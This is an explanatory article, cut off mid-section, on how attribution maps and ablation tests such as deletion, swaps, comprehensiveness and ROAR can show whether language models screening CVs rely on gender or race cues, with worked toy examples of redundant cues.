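# Attribution maps as evidence of what a language model relies on, checked against ablation tests

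## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

An attribution map gives each part of a language model's input a score for its contribution to one of the model's outputs. It is also called a saliency map, or a heatmap because software usually shows the scores as colours over the text. Some maps score internal parts of the model instead of words. In an ablation test, someone removes or changes a word or an internal part and measures what happens to the output. Researchers and auditors use both methods to find out what a model relies on, which can matter a good deal when software screens job applicants, for example. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes such software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants,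 women and older workers.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token that could come next, then converts the logits into output probabilities that add up to 1. The model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which an output, often a logit, changes when one of those numbers changes slightly.

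Suppose we give a model this one-line CV and ask it to answer yes or no to an interview: "She managed payroll for 200 people, holds a degree in accounting and captains a netball team." The model answers no. An attribution map of that answer might give "She" a score of 0.31, "netball" 0.12 and "payroll" −0.25, where positive scores mark a push towards no and negative scores a push towards yes. Most people who saw "She" highlighted in bright red would conclude that the model used the word, and many would also conclude that it turned the applicant down for being a woman.

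Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Most methods split the difference between the logit for the real text and the logit for a baseline, a neutral input such as a row of blanks. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that people commonly add a causal interpretation, taking a high score to mean that changing the word would change the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring word would.

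### Four claims in one sentence

"The model relies on gender" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing "She" changes the output |
| Swap | Replacing "She" with "He" changes the output |
| Group | Outcomes differ on average between women and men |
| Internal | The model represents the applicant's gender in its internal activity, and altering that representation changes the output |

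Some of these claims can be true of a program while others are false. Suppose a very crude screening program gives one point for a sentence with a subject and two points for any mention of rugby. Deleting "She" lowers the applicant's score by one point because the sentence no longer has a subject, but replacing "She" with "He" doesn't change the score. If more men than women list rugby, men score higher on average, even though the program never computes anyone's gender. The deletion and group claims are therefore true of this program, and the swap and internal claims are false.

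Language models show similar splits. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. The researchers then varied the descriptions separately from the names, honorifics and pronouns on 300 of the résumés. With the descriptions fixed, switching from a female to a male name, honorific and pronouns changed GPT-4o-mini's estimate by −$329 (95 percent interval −$690 to +$20), which suggests at most a very small premium for being visibly male. With the name, honorific and pronouns fixed, the male-coded descriptions raised the estimate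 by about 1 percent. An audit that swapped only names and pronouns would therefore have missed that the model favoured the complete male versions. The result does not hold for every model, since a male name, honorific and pronouns alone raised DeepSeek's estimate by $1,208.

An average can also understate how often a swap changes individual decisions. Gao and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of applicants for real job postings, identical except for a male or a female name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's 48,048 pairs, only the man got through in 1,750 and only the woman in 827. Changing the name therefore altered the decision in more than 5 percent of pairs, although the net gap was under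 2 points. Some of those changes may be due more to the particular name than to its gender, which is a reason to use many names.

Testing the internal claim requires a different experiment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) averaged a model's internal activity over texts that signalled one race, did the same for texts that signalled another, and took the difference as a "direction" for race. While the model ran, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They tried this on anonymised résumés, which had no names or pronouns to delete or swap. The only racial cue was an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed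 most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also signals prestige and region, but they had built the race direction from separate texts with no connection to these colleges, so race is the more likely explanation.

### Protected attributes, sensitive tokens and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, interpreted in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A sensitive token is a token that names or directly marks such an attribute, like "she" or "Muslim". Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use sensitive tokens to quantify the swap claim. They take the model's probability for its predicted answer, swap in the words for each other group, average the new probabilities, and record the absolute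 difference between that average and the original probability. They use the phrase "sensitive token reliance" for the largest absolute score that a map gives to any sensitive token in the text. That score is a property of the map, and whether it tracks the effect of a swap has to be tested. From here on, "reliance" always means a change in the model's output, with the kind of change stated.

A proxy is a feature that is not the protected attribute but carries information about it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates two things that people conflate under this word: capacity, which is how accurately the feature could recreate the attribute, as a postcode can often recreate race, and use, which is whether the feature actually helped produce the decision. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires both for proxy use, in the form of an association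 with the protected attribute and a causal influence on the outcome. Features can easily have capacity, even when they seem unrelated to the attribute. For example, in an audit of résumés that language models had written in German, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymisation and the removal of gendered wording, and that the terms that revealed it were themselves gender-neutral. A screening model could therefore pick up gender from these résumés, but the audit doesn't establish whether any model does.

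Tschantz also draws on a distinction from causal statistics that explains why the group claim is such weak evidence of use. The probability of rejection among applicants who have a feature can differ from the probability of rejection if someone set that feature by hand, because among real applicants a feature comes with everything that tends to go with it. The CV-screening part of *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, is built so that gender affects an applicant's rating only through things like education and work experience. Men and women can then get different ratings although no one has graded gender itself. Whether education in such a case is a proxy for gender or a fair qualification is a judgement about hiring that no experiment on the model will settle.

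### Reliance as a property of the whole model

The best-known formal definition of reliance concerns a model's accuracy over a population. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a model f, a correct answer Y, the feature of interest X₁ and all the other features X₂. A loss function L measures how wrong a prediction is. They then give each person the value of X₁ from some other, randomly chosen person and leave the rest of the record alone. Writing X₁′ for the borrowed value and E for the average over the population, model reliance is

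MR(f) = E[L(f; Y, X₁′, X₂)] / E[L(f; Y, X₁, X₂)].

A value of 2 means the model's loss doubles when X₁ is scrambled. A value of 1 means the loss stays the same, which Fisher and colleagues read as no reliance. A value below 1 means scrambling lowers the loss, which can happen, for instance, when a model treats a bad sign as a good one. Most of their results also hold if one uses the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio. To estimate the numerator from n people, they average the loss over all n(n−1) ways of pairing one person's X₁ with the rest of another person's record.

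Model reliance (MR) is calculated across all cases, whereas "the model used the word *she* in this CV" is a claim about one case. A few bad decisions barely change MR, however much they matter to the applicants affected. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and scrambling the applicants' sex adds one more, MR is 1.01. Calculating MR also requires knowing the correct answers, while making an attribution map doesn't.

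MR also measures how much a feature helps accuracy, which can be unrelated to whether the model treats people unequally. For example, suppose half of 100 women and half of 100 men are qualified, and a model accepts only the qualified men. It makes 50 errors, all of them qualified women. If we scramble the recorded sex, about half of the 100 qualified applicants are labeled "woman" and rejected, so the model again makes about 50 errors. MR is 1, although changing the recorded sex of any qualified applicant would reverse the decision. Sex is unrelated to qualification in this example, so scrambling it destroys no useful information. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore measure changes in the predictions as well as changes in the loss. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier work that measured changes in the predictions.

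Fisher and colleagues also distinguish model reliance (MR) from a common procedure in which an analyst trains a second model without the feature and compares it with the first. This comparison does not show how much either model relies on the feature. Two equally accurate models can also rely on quite different features. When Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, they had no access to its workings, so they computed the range of MR over many models that imitate its scores well. If at least one of these models relied on race, sex and possible proxies for them as much as COMPAS did, those were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores.

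### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers must distinguish between two existing criteria for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. The two are independent, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst combination. In their example, a judge believes an unfaithful explanation that accompanies a prediction of reoffending.

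A map can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For the same reason, people's opinions about whether a map "looks right" are not evidence of faithfulness. Testing what a map implies can provide evidence, for example by erasing the top-scored words and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, and they want researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their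 Social Attribution* (2020), restates faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model.

Readers can misinterpret even a faithful map. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with randomly assigned colours and asked how important a given word had been to the model. Only the colour indicated importance, yet the 7,500 ratings also varied with irrelevant properties such as word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colours of neighbouring words affect the ratings too. In the CV above, how important "She" seems to a reader may depend partly on the colour of "managed".

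### Why auditors want causal evidence, and why they reach for maps

A claim in an audit that a model relies on a feature is a claim about what the model would have done if that feature had been different. Discrimination law often works the same way. In *Bostock* the U.S. Supreme Court held that the words "because of" in Title VII include but-for causation, which directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A swap test does nearly the same thing. The court's instruction doesn't specify which thing to change, and in the résumé experiment the answer for GPT-4o-mini depended on whether the name line or the descriptive phrases were changed. Most attribution maps involve no such change. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations become causal only under assumptions that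 people rarely state. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes accordingly tell students to check high-scoring tokens by intervening on them.

Maps are attractive all the same, and cost is one reason. For a CV of 600 tokens, deleting each token in turn takes 600 extra runs of the model, and deleting every pair takes 179,700. A simple gradient map takes one run forwards and one back. (More elaborate maps cost more; Bau Lab puts one popular method, integrated gradients, at roughly 50 to 300 runs.)

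A map also scores every word at once, so an auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular feature beforehand. To run a swap test, an auditor must already have thought of the feature, found the words that carry it and chosen their counterparts. That is manageable for "she" and "he" but much harder for a line about an alumni network. An auditor working from a list of names and pronouns would miss that line, but a map would score it.

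## How are the maps computed, and how does each handle redundant cues?

Different attribution methods can give the same line of a CV very different scores, especially when two parts of the text carry the same information. Such redundancy is common in CVs, where a male first name at the top usually comes with "he" further down.

Suppose a screening model responds to those two cues. Let x₁ be 1 if the CV has the male name and 0 if the name is blank, and let x₂ be 1 or 0 in the same way for "he". The model could combine them in at least two ways:

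- An either-cue model computes f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one cue is present.
- A both-cues model computes f = x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both cues are present.

The applicant's CV has both cues, so both models output 1. Removing both cues changes the output to 0 in each model. Removing only one cue leaves the either-cue model's output at 1 but changes the both-cues model's output to 0.

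### Gradients

A token's embedding is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents the token at the model's input. For token i with embedding eᵢ, let gᵢ be the list of gradients, one for each number in eᵢ.

The gradient norm reduces the list to one score, for instance by adding up the absolute values: ‖gᵢ‖₁ = Σₖ |gᵢₖ|. It measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the token's embedding. It has no sign, so it can't show whether "he" pushed the model toward yes or toward no.

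Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products: gᵢ · eᵢ = Σₖ gᵢₖeᵢₖ. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rates stay constant as it shrinks. The score can be positive or negative and takes just as little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which uses attributions to compare language models, adopts it partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

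In the either-cue model, the rate of change is 1 − x₂ with respect to x₁ and 1 − x₁ with respect to x₂. Both rates are 0 when the name and "he" are both present, so both gradient methods give each cue a score of 0. In the both-cues model, the rates are x₂ and x₁, so each cue scores 1. An auditor who looked only at gradients would conclude that the either-cue model ignores gender cues.

Researchers call this problem saturation, because one cue has already pushed the output as high as it will go. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network very like the either-cue model. The paper's remedy, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network, so a cue can get a nonzero score even where the gradient is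 zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores for all the embedding numbers add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

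In the example, the baseline has both cues absent, so the path runs through the points (α, α). The rate for each cue is 1 − α in the either-cue model and α in the both-cues model. Both rates average ½ over the path, so each cue scores 0.5 in both models. The map now shows the reliance that the gradient missed, but it doesn't distinguish the two models, which respond differently to a deletion.

No method could do better here if its scores must add up to the whole difference and be equal for interchangeable cues. Both functions treat the two cues interchangeably and rise from 0 to 1, so each cue must score 0.5 in both models.

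Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and adding steps if they don't. With 20 steps, their formula gives 0.475 per cue in the either-cue model and 0.525 in the both-cues model, so the totals are 5 percent off. Sarpong and Commey note that with a single step and a zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input.

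The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For x₁x₂ with the baseline (1, 0), Sarpong and Commey get scores of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Likewise, in the CV, a baseline that keeps the name and blanks "he" gives "he" all the credit. In the either-cue model, the same baseline gives both cues 0 because the output never changes along the path.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They concede this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Bau Lab also lists padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding. An auditor could instead use the female version of the CV as the baseline, if the two versions line up token by token. The scores would then divide the effect of swapping the versions among the tokens.

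Integrated gradients also depends on how the model treats words that are only partly present. Suppose the both-cues model computed x₁x₂² instead of x₁x₂. The two formulas agree for every possible CV, since a cue is either present or absent, but integrated gradients would give the name ⅓ and "he" ⅔. Bau Lab's notes describe a variant whose path stays closer to the embeddings of real words, which should reduce this problem.

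### Leaving out one token

Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change:

Sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i).

A map made by removing each token in turn is itself a series of ablation tests, so it directly measures how deleting a token affects the output. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) removes a token by setting its embedding to zero, while *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) replaces it with a marker for an unknown word.

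Occlusion gives scores of 0 and 0 in the either-cue model and 1 and 1 in the both-cues model, the same as the gradient. It exactly measures the effect of removing one cue, but in the either-cue model that effect is zero because the remaining cue is enough to keep the output unchanged. Only removing both cues shows that the model relies on them, and testing every pair of tokens usually takes too much computation.

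A gentler way of removing a token can hide even more of what the model relies on. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token's position but averages over every token that could fill it, weighted by the probability the model gives each one based on the rest of the prompt. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the real token and its probability under this average.

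Suppose f is the probability of a yes, and the model gives "he" a 95 percent probability next to a male name. In the both-cues model the average is then 0.95, so "he" scores log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Yet deleting "he" would take the probability of a yes from 1 to 0. The score correctly reflects that "he" adds little information once the name is known, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know the effect of deleting the word.

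### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of words, runs the model on each result and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Write zᵢ = 1 if word i is still in the text and 0 if not. In its usual form LIME looks for the numbers w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²,

where the outer sum runs over the altered texts and π(z) gives more weight to those closer to the original. The number wᵢ is the word's score. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that can get a score, to keep the explanation readable, so an uncoloured word may simply have missed the cut.

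How LIME handles redundancy depends largely on the weights. Suppose the complete text has weight 1, each version with one cue missing has weight 0.5, and the version with both missing has weight 0.1. Each cue then scores 0.2 in the either-cue model and 0.8 in the both-cues model. With equal weights, each cue scores 0.5 in both models. As the weight on the version with both cues missing approaches zero, the scores approach those from occlusion.

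Shapley values come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players in a game. Imagine that the words arrive in random order. A word's score is the average change in the output when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of words that don't include i, and v(S) is the output with only the words in S present. In the either-cue model, the first cue to arrive adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In the both-cues model, the second adds 1 and the first adds nothing. Each cue arrives first half the time, so each cue again scores 0.5 in both models.

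Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The two methods are still closely related. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing rule, which extends Shapley's idea to quantities that vary continuously.

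Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a given definition of removing a feature (here, a word), Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus a fixed starting value add up to the model's output. Absent features get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, which is the basis of KernelSHAP. None of these properties requires a word's score to equal the effect of deleting it.

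Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of tokens, or about 10¹⁸⁰ subsets for a CV of 600 tokens. Sampling random orders in which to add the tokens makes estimating the values feasible, but each order still takes about as many runs as there are tokens. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and the SHAP methods, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, need several hundred thousand forward runs, which it considers impractical for large language models. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens takes considerably fewer runs.

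Computing v(S) also requires choosing what replaces the missing words. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the expected output given the words that remain, though their approximations often treat features as independent. This definition can give credit to a word that the model doesn't use. Suppose half of all applicants are men, "he" appears exactly when the name is male, and the model uses only the name, so f = x₁. Knowing that the CV contains "he" raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. "He" therefore scores 0.25, the same as the name, although deleting it never changes the output. Filling the gaps with blanks instead gives the name a score of 1 and "he" a score of 0.

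Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Some researchers want to intervene on features because conditioning treats association as causation. Others prefer conditioning because intervening tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a male name with "she". For an audit of reliance, intervening seems clearly better, since reliance is about what happens when a feature changes.

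### Attention weights, rollout and AT2

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer updates a token's representation by mixing in information from other positions, in proportions called attention weights. Each layer has several "heads", each with its own set of weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Computing a map of these weights requires no backward pass or altered texts. The map shows where a layer takes information from, but not how that information affects the output.

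The formula for f therefore doesn't determine an attention map. Suppose the position that produces the answer puts weight 0.4 on the name, 0.4 on "he" and 0.2 on itself. Later steps could compute the either-cue rule or the both-cues rule from this mixture, and the attention map would be the same.

A further difficulty is that by the later layers each position already holds information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace it back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get a table of weights W. A transformer layer adds its result to what was already at each position, so they mix W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own content:

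A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Rollout multiplies these tables through the layers. For example, suppose that in layer 1 the position of "he" puts weight 0.6 on the name and 0.4 on itself, while the answer position attends only to itself. In layer 2 the answer position puts 0.8 on "he" and 0.2 on itself, so the layer 2 attention map gives the name zero weight. After the adjustment, the layer 1 weights for "he" are 0.3 on the name and 0.7 on itself, and the layer 2 weights for the answer position are 0.4 on "he" and 0.6 on itself. Rollout therefore gives the name 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, "he" 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the answer position the remaining 0.6.

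*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that words like "influence" here refer to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's internal states evolve. *AtMan* points out that rollout also ignores which output one wants to explain, so its maps for "yes" and "no" are identical. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that read only backwards, as most text-generating models do, early tokens collect more attention because they are visible from more positions. Unless one corrects for it, rollout inherits this bias towards early tokens, which in a CV often include the applicant's name.

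Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use ablations to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Attnₗₕ(s),

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention from the generated text to s in head h of layer l, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random halves of the tokens 32 times in each, and fitted the scores to predict how the probability of the response changed. This costs about 64,000 forward runs for each language model. Afterwards, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as one forward run.

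AT2 doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. If each token has a 50% chance of being removed, the four combinations of the two cues are equally common, and the best linear fit gives the cues equal scores in both models. AT2 is also trained for correlation with the measured changes, which determines the proportions between scores but not their overall size.

The results for the two cues are as follows, with the cost for a CV of 600 tokens.

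| Method | What a score measures | Either-cue model | Both-cues model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Sensitivity to tiny changes | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Straight-line estimate of removal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from a baseline | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
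| Occlusion | Effect of removing this token alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 601 forward runs |
| LIME | Slope of a weighted linear fit | Between 0 and 0.5 each | Between 0.5 and 1 each | Often thousands of forward runs |
| Shapley values | Average effect over all orders of arrival | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | About 600 forward runs per sampled order |
| Attention rollout | Where information could have come from | Not determined by f | Not determined by f | 1 forward run |
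| AT2 | Predicted effect of random removals | Equal scores | Equal scores | About 64,000 forward runs once, then under 1 per text |

A score of zero from a gradient or occlusion is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores gender. A score of 0.5 from integrated gradients or Shapley values doesn't mean that deleting the word would change the output by 0.5, and in this example deleting it never does.

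Four runs, one for each combination of cues present or absent, are enough to tell the two models apart. The quantity f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is −1 when either cue suffices and +1 when the model needs both. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that give such scores to pairs of features, including the Shapley–Taylor index and integrated Hessians. These methods are most practical when an auditor already has a short list of cues.

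### Choices that change the picture but not the model

Even with the method and model fixed, someone has to decide how to turn thousands of numbers into a few colours, including whether to keep the sign. In the CV from the previous section, "She" scored 0.31 towards a no and "payroll" scored −0.25. On a map that shows only magnitudes, the two words look almost equally important, and a reader can't tell that they pushed in opposite directions.

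How the products of gradient and input are combined across embedding dimensions can also change the ranking of words. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the products were 0.6 and −0.5 for "he" and 0.2 and 0.2 for "payroll". Adding them gives "he" 0.1 and "payroll" 0.4. Taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives "he" 0.78 and "payroll" 0.28. Averaging would rank the words in the same order as adding, because every token has the same number of dimensions.

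Many names consist of several tokens, so researchers have to merge the tokens' scores. If a name has four tokens that each score 0.1, the name scores 0.4 by addition and 0.1 by averaging. Adding therefore tends to make names with more tokens, which are often rarer in the training text, look more important. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that L1 norms and squared L2 norms can be added up from tokens to words. When signed scores are added, tokens at +0.3 and −0.3 cancel out. If occlusion removes only one token, the others may still identify the name, much like the two cues in the either-cue model, so removing the whole name is safer.

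Software often rescales the colours for each text, for example by dividing every score by the largest. If "she" scores 0.01 in one CV and every other word scores less, "she" appears in the brightest red. In another CV, "she" might score 0.3 but appear paler because another word scores 0.6. Cohen-Wang and colleagues rescale this way when they draw the weights of individual attention heads, which is fine for seeing which words a head weights most, but an auditor who wants to compare applicants needs the raw scores.

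Rescaling can also be part of the calculation itself. To explain why a model preferred one answer to another, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) computes KernelSHAP scores for each answer, divides each set by its L2 norm and subtracts one set from the other. After this rescaling, the differences no longer add up to the difference between the two outputs.

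The choice of which output to explain probably matters most. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that a language model produces a distribution over its whole vocabulary, so most maps explain just one number taken from it. *ABLE*, for instance, scores each question token separately for each answer option, so a question with four options gets four maps.

A map of the logit for "yes" can mislead because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A word that raises the logits for "yes" and "no" by 3 each scores 3 on that map, although it doesn't affect the choice between them. Mapping the difference between the two logits avoids this. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach for models that sort patients into high and low risk. It adds up the probabilities of the different tokens for each answer,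 takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums, and draws the attribution scores on a colour scale centred at zero.

Probabilities are easier to understand, but they flatten out near 0 and 1. In a choice between yes and no, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the map of a very confident answer can be nearly blank.

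Whether two cues are redundant can depend on whether the map explains the logit difference or the probability. Suppose the logit difference between yes and no is −2 with neither the male name nor "he", and each cue adds 4. Removing one cue then lowers the logit difference by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the cues are additive on this scale. But the probability of a yes is 0.12 with neither cue, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Removing one cue lowers it by only 0.12, while removing both lowers it by 0.88. The cues would therefore look largely redundant in an occlusion map of the probability, but not in one of the logit difference.

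## Which ablation tests can check a map, and when do they mislead?

Attribution methods can disagree widely about the same CV, so an auditor needs a check that isn't another map. The usual check is to change the text and run the model again. But an auditor can change the text in several ways, and a map can agree with the results of one and not another.

### Deleting a word and swapping it

The simplest test deletes a single token or replaces it with a mask token or another word. Suppose a screening model gives a CV a score of 0.60 with "he", 0.60 with "she" and 0.45 with no pronoun. Deleting "he" lowers the score by 0.15, while replacing "he" with "she" changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the score depends on whether there is a pronoun but not on which one, so the drop of 0.15 is not evidence of sex discrimination.

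Deletion can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose another model scores the CV at 0.60 with "he", 0.60 with no pronoun and 0.50 with "she". Deleting "he" leaves the score at 0.60, so an auditor who tested only men's CVs would not discover that "she" lowers women's scores by 0.10.

Simple algebra connects the two tests:

f(he) − f(she) = [f(he) − f(none)] − [f(she) − f(none)].

The swap effect is the difference between the two deletion effects. The gap left in the sentence affects the score equally in both deletions, so its effect cancels out. The swap is therefore the better test for a claim about unequal treatment, and an auditor who can only delete words should delete them in both versions of the CV.

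A fair test of a map also has to make the kind of change that the map's baseline represents. If integrated gradients starts from blank embeddings and gives "he" a high score in the model that treats both pronouns alike, the map correctly describes the difference between a pronoun and a blank, not between "he" and "she". Most words in a CV, such as "payroll", have no natural counterpart to swap in, so deletion or masking is the only test available for most of a map.

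### Removing or keeping the top-scored tokens

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two tests that remove many tokens at once. Let f(x) be the model's probability for its original answer, and let r be the tokens that a map scores highest. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should nearly restore the original confidence. Both scores depend on how many top-scored tokens are selected, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, plus a term for an empty selection.

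For example, suppose a model rejects an applicant with a probability of 0.90.

| Top-scored tokens | Probability without them | Drop | Probability with only them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
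| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.15 |

The comprehensiveness of this map is 0.25 and its sufficiency is 0.15. The negative number means that the model is slightly more confident with half of the CV than with all of it. Other researchers average over different fractions, so numbers from different papers can't always be compared. For example, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) removes tokens one at a time until none are left and averages over every step.

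Zhou and Shah also point out that both measures depend only on how a map ranks the tokens. Two maps that give "she" scores of 0.31 and 0.02 get the same result if they rank the tokens in the same order. High comprehensiveness therefore doesn't confirm the size of any score. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) use "soft" versions of the measures that randomly mask part of each token's internal representation in proportion to its score, so the sizes matter too.

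Neither average is strong evidence about any one word. If "she" ranks twelfth among 100 tokens, the tests remove it only along with at least eleven others, so a claim about "she" requires testing that word separately.

Another reason low sufficiency is weak evidence is that many selections of words can be enough for the same answer. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) typically tried up to about 1,000 random selections of tokens per text and kept the best one. On BERT, a language model from 2018, these selections had better sufficiency than LIME's in nine of ten comparisons. Words found this way can restore the model's confidence without being the ones it used in the full text.

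### Removing a feature and retraining

A model might lose confidence after an ablation because it has lost information or because the altered input looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new models from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, these models should lose more accuracy than models trained on images with random pixels removed.

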